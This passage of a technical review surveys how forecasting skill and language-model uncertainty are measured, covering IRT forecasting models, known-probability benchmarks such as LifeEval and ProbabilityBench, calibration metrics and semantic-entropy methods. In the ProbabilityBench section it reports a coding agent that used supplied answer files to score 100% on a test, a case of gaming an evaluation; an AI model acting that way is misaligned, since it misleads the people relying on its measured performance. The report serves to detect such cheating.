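*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapts item response theory to probability forecasts. Its estimate of a forecaster's expertise depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, in which events with higher discrimination count more. Bo and colleagues applied the model to 241 people who forecast 157 geopolitical events. It fitted 22 events poorly, and these had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all events. The 22 included 13 of the 32 events that changed the status quo but 7 of the 120 that preserved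 it. Bo and colleagues conclude that some surprising events are inherently unpredictable and can't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

Giving surprises less weight can reward overconfidence, however. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and counts only one eighth as much if it happens, roughly the ratio of 0.3 to 2.29. A forecaster who correctly says 10% has an expected weighted loss of 0.019, while one who says 0% has a loss of 0.0125. The overconfident forecaster scores better because the weighting discounts the cases that expose the mistake. In practice, the distortion may be small. The expertise estimates explained 39% of the variation in 130 forecasters' Brier scores the following year, slightly more than the 37% explained by their past Brier scores.

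The method can handle forecasters who answer different questions, as long as all the questions test the same skill. In simulations by Bo and colleagues, the correlation between true and estimated expertise fell from 0.97 with complete data to between 0.85 and 0.88 when 80% of the forecasts were missing. Those simulations removed forecasts from a shared set of events, which is easier than comparing groups with no events in common.

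*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* extends item response theory to forecasts of quantities, such as the annual change in food prices. Its model includes a term, labeled "irreducible uncertainty", for the error that all forecasters share on a question. An unforeseeable shock could cause such an error, but so could a clue that everyone overlooked.

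## What do tests with known probabilities show about language models?

A researcher who knows the true probability, Q, of every outcome in a test can measure a model's ignorance case by case by comparing each stated probability with Q. This doesn't require a market price or other forecasters' results to allow for luck. Two benchmarks from 2026 make this possible for language models. LifeEval takes its probabilities from official statistics, and ProbabilityBench calculates them from rules its designers wrote.

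### Guessing a lifespan

In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues tell a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, for an American man who has reached 25, a model might guess 78 and give a 35% chance of being within five years.

Scoring this answer doesn't require a real man or a real death. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give q_i, the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and from these it is easy to calculate S_i, the chance that the person reaches age i at all. A guess of k with a margin of r years is then right with probability

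p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages from k − r to k + r

Each question also has a ceiling, which is the value of p for the best possible guess. The average ceiling is 56.8%. Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which their makers market as working through a problem before answering, and six ordinary chat models:

| Models | Ceiling | Average chance that the guess is right | Average confidence | ECE |
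|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 56.8% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Chat | 56.8% | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

The ceiling makes it possible to measure poor guesses separately from misplaced confidence. The reasoning models lost 2.6 percentage points to poor guesses, and the chat models lost 4.0. The reasoning models' average confidence was 0.7 points too low, while the chat models' was 13.7 points too high. The chat models were almost as good at guessing lifespans but much worse at judging how reliable their guesses were. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case, losing 3.8 points to poor guesses while being overconfident by 26.8 points.

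An ordinary test would show only that the chat models were wrong about 47% of the time. The life tables show that 43 of those 47 percentage points were unavoidable for anyone who knew only the person's sex and minimum age.

### A hard-easy effect without luck

When the margin was one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. At twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. They were about 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and about 12 points underconfident on the easiest.

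Unlike the false hard-easy effect described earlier, this pattern can't come from luck in the outcomes, because the scores don't use outcomes. The life tables fix each question's difficulty before any model answers, and the score is itself a probability.

Random errors near 0% tend to push confidence up, so the ends of the confidence scale could still contribute. If the errors were normally distributed, though, they would need a standard deviation of more than 70 points to raise an average of 9.6% to 34.2%. Rounding also has too small an effect. The chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, but rounding to the nearest 5% moves an answer by at most 2.5 points.

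Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. They define difficulty as 100% minus the ceiling. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means confidence does not respond to difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty.

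Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. An AI judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. Memorization might therefore explain part of the reasoning models' lead, but good calibration was possible without it, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 and showed strong signs in only 0.1% of its answers. The hard-easy effect also remained in the answers without these signs. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

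### How to give a bankruptcy an exact probability

A life table covers only one subject. *ProbabilityBench* allows more varied questions because Dai and colleagues invented the process that produces the outcomes. In their credit-risk world, each company has eight characteristics, such as its cash reserves and its access to refinancing, and each characteristic has three levels with fixed probabilities. A company defaults if

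cash generation + cash reserves + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due

The residual, R, stands for everything else that could affect the company, and no memo reveals its value. R is 0 in 76% of cases, +1 or −1 in 18%, and +3 or −3 in the remaining 6%.

The healthcare company from the first section, whose true chance of default is 12.3%, shows how the calculation works. After adjustments for the economy, the company's reliance on three customers and its flexibility, its cash generation is 5.5 units. Its refinancing is 0 and its debt service is 2. The memo doesn't mention the cash reserves, which can be 1, 3 or 5, or the principal due, which can be 1, 3 or 6. The company therefore defaults if 5.5 + reserves + R is less than 2 + principal. The benchmark's published probabilities give:

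| Cash reserves | Principal due | Chance of this combination | Chance of default if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11.25% | 97% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.75% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.00% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 12.15% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All others | | 62.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | | 12.3% |

The same table splits the memo's irreducible Brier loss of 0.108 into two parts. Someone who also knew the reserves and the principal would still have an expected loss of 0.016, which comes from the residual. The other 0.092 comes from not knowing those facts.

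A program turns the visible facts into a memo, using one fixed phrase for each category and a fixed template for each number. A reader can recover every visible fact from the memo, and the wording adds no other information about the outcome, so the exact probability still applies to the text. Each memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the number of employees, so the model has to work out which details matter.

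The peer-review world has the same design. A submission is accepted if it has no serious technical flaw and a weighted total of its qualities, plus a residual, is at least 11.5. The residual represents the inconsistency of real reviewing committees.

Dai and colleagues can hide more facts or make the residual more active, and each change raises the Bayes error:

| World | Facts hidden | Bayes error, no residual | Standard residual | Residual active twice as often |
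|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | 0% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Peer review | Novelty | 7.5% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Peer review | Novelty and technical validity | 9.2% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Credit risk | None | 0% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Credit risk | Cash reserves | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Credit risk | Cash reserves and principal due | 15.8% | 16.7% | 17.6% |

Two peer-review versions have almost the same Bayes error, 9.2% and 9.1%, for different reasons. Complete memos would allow perfect predictions in the version with two hidden facts and no residual, but would leave an error of 3.4% in the version with one hidden fact and the standard residual. On real data, a researcher could not control hidden facts and the residual separately or know how much each contributed to the error.

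### Sixteen models against the true probability

Dai and colleagues compared eight ordinary language models with eight "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then gave a probability for a new memo with one fact hidden. Each model answered 900 such cases in each world. The researchers scored the answers by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability, which is the avoidable part of the expected log score.

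GPT-5.6 Terra gave the probabilities closest to the true ones in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in credit risk. Both are general-purpose models that cost much more than the decision models. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in both worlds. Overall, more expensive models did not consistently give better probabilities. The rankings are based on averages over three sets of cases, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

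A separate experiment varied the number of examples for two of the models. In peer review, the average divergences were:

| Model | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a decision model | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model | 0.199 | 0.411 |

A forecaster who ignored the memos and always stated the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would have a divergence of about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than that, although its results varied a lot between sets of cases. Dai and colleagues do not identify the cause. Luna may have found patterns in chance results, since each example shows a single outcome and not a probability. In credit risk, more examples helped both models, but they helped Jev more.

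Knowing the true probabilities makes it possible to calculate how much of a log score is unavoidable. Jev's expected log score with 50 examples was about 0.40, and a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.19.

Exact probabilities can also reveal cheating. In one credit-risk test, Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers and told it to maximize its test accuracy. The agent wrote a program that looked up the answers and got 100% right, although the best possible predictor would have an expected accuracy of only 97.5%. Measured against the true probabilities, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%. Without the answer file, the program got 83.8% right.

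### Testing the measuring tools

Researchers normally can't check an estimate of the Bayes error, because they don't know the true value. *ProbabilityBench* provides that value, and the nearest-neighbor methods described earlier estimated it poorly. Even with 4,000 cases, the range between their lower and upper limits often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the memos left out no information. Adding more cases narrowed the gap only slowly.

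The credit-risk world has 78,732 combinations of relevant facts, so a case's nearest neighbor often has a different true probability, and the method counts the difference as randomness. Suppose 15% of neighboring pairs disagree for this reason when the memos include every relevant fact. The method's lower limit on the error rate is then 8.2%, more than three times the true 2.6%. A developer whose model had an error rate of 9% would conclude that it was nearly as accurate as possible, when most of its errors were avoidable. Leaving out the irrelevant details lowered the estimates, but they were still too high.

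Calibration measures have a similar bias. Dai and colleagues tested multicalibration error, which checks calibration within many groups, such as healthcare companies or companies in a contraction, and reports the largest gap after weighting each by its size. The exact probabilities have a true error of zero, but their measured error was above zero at every sample size. Weather forecasters found the same small-sample bias, and taking a maximum makes it worse. Credit risk has 45 groups plus the whole population, each with ten confidence bins, which gives up to 460 gaps, and the largest will nearly always be partly due to chance.

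*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports a model's calibration error relative to the error that a perfectly calibrated predictor would show by chance in a matching test. This adjusts for test size, since a raw error of 0.04 might be excellent in a test of 100 questions and poor in a test of 100,000.

Dai and colleagues also tested what a few repeated outcomes can reveal, using Ahdritz and colleagues' method for predicting how true probabilities vary within a group of cases. In credit risk, with two facts hidden and two outcomes per case, the predictions closely matched the proportions seen in the pairs, with an average error of 0.017. But their average distance from the distribution of true probabilities was 0.144.

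Almost all of that distance comes from having only two outcomes per case. If every case has a true probability of 50%, the proportion of "yes" outcomes will be 0% for a quarter of the cases and 100% for another quarter, on average. A model that predicted these proportions perfectly would be 25 points away from the true probabilities on average. The gap shrank steadily as Dai and colleagues increased the number of outcomes per case to 50.

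### Probabilities that a model can calculate

*ProbabilityBench* requires a model to infer from examples how the facts affect the outcome. Other tests put everything needed for the answer in the prompt, so an error can't come from missing knowledge of the world.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) contains the simplest test with known probabilities, a dataset of 365 questions. Each is about an event whose probability is stated in the text or can be calculated from it. Porcedda put each question to Jev in three formats. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points when it judged whether the event was true, 11 points when it rated the truth of the statement on a ten-level scale, and 24 points when it chose between "True" and "False". Jev had the same information each time, so much of the error in the last format must come from how it expresses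 a probability.

Porcedda suggests that Jev leaves out a hidden third answer, "uncertain", and shares its probability between the other two. A formula based on this idea halved the error to 12 points. But Porcedda fitted the formula to this benchmark, so the improvement is weak evidence for the explanation.

In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their own small decision model on 96 questions about dice, hidden prizes and other random experiments. One is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door that the player didn't choose. The prize is then behind the player's door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. A model that puts 100% on the other door picks the likelier door but gives the wrong probability.

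Temperature scaling, fitted on separate data, cut the model's ECE on these questions from 0.213 to 0.089 and its expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550. Zhu and colleagues use Brier's original scale, on which even a perfect forecast for a fair die scores 0.83, so 0.550 is not necessarily a poor score. Only half of the test questions are distinct, since the other half repeat them with the answers in reverse order.

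A harder task is to update a probability as evidence arrives. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, models watch a coin with an unknown bias and predict the next flip. If every bias is equally plausible at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

which is 70% after six heads in eight flips. More flips reduce the ignorance about the coin's bias, but the next flip remains random. A coin with a 75% chance of heads should lead to forecasts near 75% and never near 100%. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%, as if the evidence had made the next flip certain.

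The seven models in that study were older open ones with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that reasoning makes a large difference. They invented classes of proteins and experiments for telling them apart, and gave the models the relevant probabilities. After each experimental result, they compared the models' beliefs with the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the answers exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When the calculation had no exact solution, models that could run code came close to the right answer.

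Arithmetic is therefore no longer the main obstacle for current reasoning models when the prompt states all the probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna used reasoning in *ProbabilityBench* and still made large errors, because it first had to find out which facts mattered and by how much.

Stating a probability is also different from acting on it. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which played card, dice and board games and stated their beliefs about the opponent's hidden position. To match the correct beliefs, the models would have had to move 25% to 29% of their probability to other possibilities. The correct beliefs assume an opponent who plays almost perfectly, which only one of the four opponents did. The models' moves were a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for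 random moves. The researchers asked for the beliefs separately, after the move, so the models may have acted on beliefs they did not state.

### Estimating real quantities

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of the real world with 178 statistics that few people would have published, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The model gives a probability distribution for each statistic. People's weights vary widely, but their average is a single number. The model is prompted to describe its uncertainty about that average, not the variation between people, so the test measures only ignorance, apart from small sampling errors in the source data.

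The models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five randomly chosen cases. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than such an average on 74% of health statistics, 51% of company finance statistics and 37% of salary statistics. Combining its estimates with five real cases gave a more accurate result than the five cases alone about 70% of the time in each field.

A model's stated uncertainty predicted its error well on health statistics, but not reliably on the other two subjects. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning had little effect. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

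### Do the results carry over to ordinary questions?

The rules in *ProbabilityBench* are invented, so a model that understands real companies very well could still score badly, and its divergence from the benchmark's formula would be counted as ignorance. Dai and colleagues chose the probabilities and wrote the memos from templates, so the results measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar process from examples more than how well it predicts real defaults. This objection doesn't apply to the tests of measurement methods. If a method overestimates the Bayes error when the true value is known, there is little reason to trust it on similar data where the value is unknown.

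LifeEval uses real statistics, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its unusual task may not generalize. Their own results support the warning. They gave the same models several ordinary question sets, with these calibration errors (ECE):

| Model | Lifespans | True-or-false trivia | Reading passages | Logic | Judging supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
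| o3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

o3 was among the best calibrated models on lifespans, but on reading passages it stated 76% confidence and got 98% right, which gave it a larger calibration error than Llama's. Claude Sonnet 4 also did well on lifespans, but it was 96% confident when judging answers supplied by the researchers, about half of which were wrong. The logic and reading sets are small, with 86 and 173 questions, but differences this large are not due to chance. A good score on lifespans is therefore poor evidence of good calibration elsewhere. However, weaker models were very overconfident on logic questions, and the direction of that error fits the hard-easy effect in LifeEval.

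Training studies give mixed evidence on whether calibration is a general skill. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it answered very few of them correctly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors to estimate confidence from models' internal activations. The predictors worked on new datasets that needed similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

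*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tests models on predicting facts about individuals from their answers to a US census survey. The answers a model sees don't fully determine the outcome, so a calibrated model must account for both inherent randomness and its own ignorance. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) extended this approach to more datasets and found that models' probabilities were often consistently too high or consistently too low. The models still ranked people well by risk on many of the tasks, so recalibration could remove much of the error.

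The census survey covers about 3.2 million people, so a researcher could treat people who gave the same few answers as repeats of one case. This approach would measure a model's ignorance about real people almost as directly as *ProbabilityBench* measures it for invented companies.

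## Do methods that split a language model's uncertainty work?

Researchers rarely know the true probabilities behind a question, so they have proposed many methods to estimate inherent randomness and ignorance from a model's behavior. Most of these methods detect ignorance reasonably well when each question has one right answer, but such questions have no inherent randomness to separate from ignorance. On questions with several valid answers, the best-known methods often do little better than guessing.

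### Semantic entropy and a shared formula

Many of the methods build on semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced. Like the agreement measure described earlier, it starts from several sampled answers, grouped by meaning. If p_i is the estimated probability of each meaning, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If seven of ten answers name Paris and three name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten name Paris, it is zero.

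Semantic entropy measures how unsure the model is but not why. To split it, researchers create several variants of the model or the question, collect the answers for each variant, and average the resulting distributions. The total then has two parts:

entropy of the average distribution = average entropy of the variants + disagreement among the variants

The disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of variant. Suppose a model has to choose between "head" and "tail" as the meaning of "kichwa", and there are two variants:

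| Probability of "head", variant 1 | Probability of "head", variant 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

(The parts in the middle row are rounded.)

In an ensemble, the variants are different models. If every model had learned the true probabilities, they would all agree, so researchers treat their disagreement as ignorance and their average entropy as randomness.

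Training several large models is expensive, so other methods change the question instead. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewords the question without changing its meaning. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" becomes "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The paper measures spread with a variance rather than an entropy, but the split has the same form. It also treats disagreement between the answers to different rewordings as ignorance, because a model that understood the question would give the same answers whatever the wording.

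In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask a language model to clarify a question in several ways. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" might become a question about the US in one version and about France in another. Disagreement among the answers to these versions suggests that the original question was ambiguous, so Hou and colleagues treat that disagreement as randomness and any doubt that remains after clarification as ignorance.

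### Opposite labels for the same quantity

The formula is the same in each case, but the labels are reversed:

| What varies | Label for disagreement | Label for average entropy or spread |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ignorance | Randomness |
| The wording (Cox and colleagues) | Ignorance | Randomness |
| The clarification (Hou and colleagues) | Randomness | Ignorance |

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) note that Hou and colleagues depart from the standard split, and they do the same. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" The model always answers "the New York Yankees" when the question is clarified to mean teams, and Yogi Berra when it is clarified to mean players. All of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the clarifications, so the method correctly attributes it to the question.

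The reversal makes sense if each clarification has a different meaning, but some don't. To test whether total uncertainty predicts mistakes on factual questions and school mathematics, Hou and colleagues produced the "clarifications" by asking a model to rephrase the question. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, defines the clarifications of factual questions as alternative ways of stating them, which is the same as paraphrasing. If rewording a question about a settled fact changes the model's answer, Cox and colleagues' method counts the change as ignorance, while Azizi's counts it as randomness. The change should count as ignorance because a settled fact involves no randomness.

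Neither set of labels is right in every case:

| Case | Label if disagreement means ignorance | Label if disagreement means randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, every variant says 50% | Randomness (right) | Ignorance (wrong) |
| "Kichwa", every variant says 50% | Randomness (wrong) | Ignorance (right) |
| "Kichwa", each variant is certain of a different meaning | Ignorance (right) | Randomness (wrong) |

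Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of ignorance assumes that all randomness comes from ambiguity, so it doesn't account for coin tosses and other chance events. They recommend their method mainly for detecting ambiguity.

### Can clarifications detect ambiguity?

Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions that people have marked as ambiguous or clear. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. Disagreement reached 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. It reached 0.90 with the clarifications that came with the dataset. The formula can therefore detect ambiguity well if the clarifications are good, but good ones are hard to write because the dataset's ambiguities are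 often subtle, and some become apparent only after reading Wikipedia.

Walha and colleagues improved on this method by measuring how similar answers are instead of grouping equivalent ones, so that "extremely high" and "somewhat high" count as partly alike. But when Azizi used a version of their formula with open models that wrote their own clarifications, the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was only 0.53 to 0.63. Azizi warns that a clarification may not fully resolve an ambiguity, and that uncertainty within a set of clarifications may not match the question's real ambiguity.

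### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Another approach is to ask whether a better model would also be unsure. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. (Ahdritz was also the lead author of the work on higher-order calibration.) They used LLaMA 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the truth about a model with 7 billion. Their method has three steps:

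1. Find places in a text where the small model is unsure of the next token.
2. Run the large model on the same text. If it is nearly certain, label the small model's doubt as ignorance. If it is also unsure, label the doubt as randomness.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the small model's internal activations.

After training, the probe no longer needs the large model. On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, it had an AUROC of 0.93. The small model's entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.54, because Ahdritz and colleagues had chosen only places where that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The probe also worked on types of text it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from a question-and-answer site.

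These figures come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out places where the large model was only moderately unsure. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those places, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%.

A greater problem is that the large model has gaps in its knowledge too. If it hasn't learned what "kichwa" means either, the method labels the small model's uncertainty as randomness. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and call the category "aleatoric-like". A better large model would move some cases from randomness to ignorance, even though the text and the small model stayed the same. The signal-to-noise paradox in climate forecasting is a similar warning about treating a model as the truth.

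### Suggesting an answer to the model

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They show the model a text completed with one of its own candidate answers, then show it the original text again as if it began a new document. For example, the model reads "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", followed by "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the model now strongly favors one continuation, this suggests that it lacked a fact and picked one up from the first document. If it is still unsure, many continuations are probably valid.

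They first tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions. Half of the question types had a fixed answer and the others had a new random answer each time. The first digit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or random. The model copied suggested answers to the fixed questions, even wrong ones, and ignored suggestions on the random questions.

Real text has no such digit. With LLaMA 65B supplying the labels, the method had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for a 30-billion-parameter model. On Pythia, another family of models, the AUROC was about 0.54, which is close to chance.

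Yadkori and colleagues developed a related method, iterative prompting, for questions with several valid answers. As Tomov and colleagues describe it, the researcher puts a possible answer in the prompt, asks the question again and measures how much the model's probabilities change. They should change less if the model has learned the subject well. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions, citing research on how models respond when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

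Both methods resemble the training on pairs of answers described earlier, in which a model sees one answer before predicting another. But models trained on pairs learned from real data how much the first answer should change their prediction. A model without that training might copy a suggested answer by default or ignore one that it should have used.

### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

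Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why semantic entropy has done well in earlier tests. They define randomness as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and ignorance as the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. On a question with one right answer, ignorance is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer.

High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If there are two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.5, neither answer can have a probability above about 80%. That limit applies to the right answer too, so the ignorance is at least about −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

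Low entropy guarantees less, because a model can be confidently wrong. But confident mistakes are expensive, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Let g be the lowest probability that the model's top answer can have when its entropy is below some limit. Among the questions below that limit, the share with an ignorance of at most −ln g is at least

1 − average loss / (−ln(1 − g) × share of questions below the limit)

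For example, if the entropy is at most 0.325, the top answer has a probability of at least 90%. A mistake then gives a loss of at least −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If the model's average loss is 0.2 and it is this confident on 80% of questions, at least 89% of those confident answers have an ignorance of 0.11 or less.

The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Disagreement among the members cannot exceed the total entropy, so strong disagreement implies high entropy, which implies that the ensemble's average forecast is far from the truth.

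### Why it fails when there are several

If a question can have several valid answers, neither guarantee holds. Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a one-third chance each. Its ignorance is zero if the true distribution is also one third each, but ln 3, or about 1.10, if only one of the three is ever right. The model's output is identical in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from this output alone.

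Tomov and colleagues prove that this is true of any answer distribution. The true distribution might match the model's exactly, leaving no ignorance, or it might put all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely, in which case the ignorance is at least ln K for K possible answers. This resembles the earlier result about the two football leagues, except that here even unlimited samples from the model would not help.

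Ensembles have a similar problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, but their average forecast is perfect if the three answers are equally likely. However, the proof uses that average to measure the ensemble's error. Each model on its own would be badly wrong, and the disagreement correctly shows that at least two of them are.

The main difficulty is not knowing how much randomness a question has. If a question is known to be a coin toss, entropy is still informative, but high entropy is a good sign rather than the bad sign it is on a trivia question. A forecast of 50% on a coin toss has the highest possible entropy and no ignorance, while a forecast of 99% has low entropy and an ignorance of 1.61.

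The proof doesn't rule out methods that use more than the answer distribution, such as probes of a model's internal activations. A probe that reliably identified questions with one answer could show when to trust entropy.

### A test with answer frequencies from Wikipedia

To test these methods, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several valid answers and a true probability for each. They took questions from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded them to ask for a single answer, such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They then searched 65 million passages from English Wikipedia for each answer together with a keyword from the question. A language model checked that each passage stated the fact. Elsa had 188 mentions and Anna had 91, so their estimated probabilities are 67% and 33%.

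This produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has one answer. They tested the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. (Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests.)

Their measure was concordance. For two questions on which a model's true ignorance differs, it is the chance that a method gives the higher score to the one with more ignorance. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range over the six models:

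| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe using a small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

(The three models in an ensemble share one score, so that row covers only two ensembles.)

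Disagreement among models was the most consistent method on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA. Iterative prompting did about as badly as semantic entropy, even though it was designed for questions like those in MAQA. Performance fell as the true randomness rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many methods ranked ignorance in the wrong order, as expected from the coin example.

Tomov and colleagues' probes did much worse than those of Ahdritz and colleagues, but their task was harder. They had to predict how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, while Ahdritz and colleagues' probes had to predict whether a text has essentially one continuation.

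Larger models made the contrast sharper. For semantic entropy on four sizes of Gemma 3, the concordance was:

| Dataset | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| MAQA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the valid answers and guess widely, so their high entropy indicates ignorance. Larger models know the answers, and their entropy increasingly reflects the variety of valid answers. Today's leading models are much larger than any in this test, so for them semantic entropy may be an even weaker sign of ignorance on questions with several valid answers.

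### Are Wikipedia counts true probabilities?

One objection is that the number of times Wikipedia mentions an answer doesn't measure the probability that the answer is right. For example, a passage that lists heat, fuel and oxygen together adds one to each count, but the counts don't show how often people would name each one if asked for a single component of the fire triangle.

Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that a perfect model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, which commonly includes Wikipedia. They also cite evidence that models' answer probabilities correlate with the counts. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows.

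In one of two checks, the researchers replaced Wikipedia with two larger collections of training text. The estimated probabilities were similar for most questions, and so were the results. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA was 0.55 with Wikipedia and 0.55 and 0.53 with the other two collections. On AmbigQA, it was 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. The results therefore probably don't depend on a peculiarity of Wikipedia, but all three versions assume that mentions indicate probability.

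The other check accounts for sampling error in the counts. The fire triangle question has only 88 mentions, so each estimated share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. When Tomov and colleagues treated the true probabilities as uncertain, the concordance on MAQA fell from 0.55 to as low as 0.50. They consider this further support for their findings, but the support is weak because a noisier target would lower a good method's score too.

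Whether the counts are the right target depends on what users want. A chatbot that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its ignorance on this measure is about 0.9 because it never says "Anna". Instruction-tuned models often give the same answer almost every time, so their poor results may partly reflect an unsuitable target. An unsuitable target doesn't explain the results for ordinary models, whose training rewards them for matching the frequencies in text. Their concordance for semantic entropy on MAQA was only 0.52 to 0.59.

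The paper describes the results as "near-random", which is too harsh for AmbigQA. When the task was only to separate questions where the model's ignorance was high from those where it was low, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma 3 12B, depending on the cutoff. Tomov and colleagues attribute this largely to the many AmbigQA questions where one answer dominates, which fits their theory. The mathematical results don't depend on the counts.

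### Newer proposals

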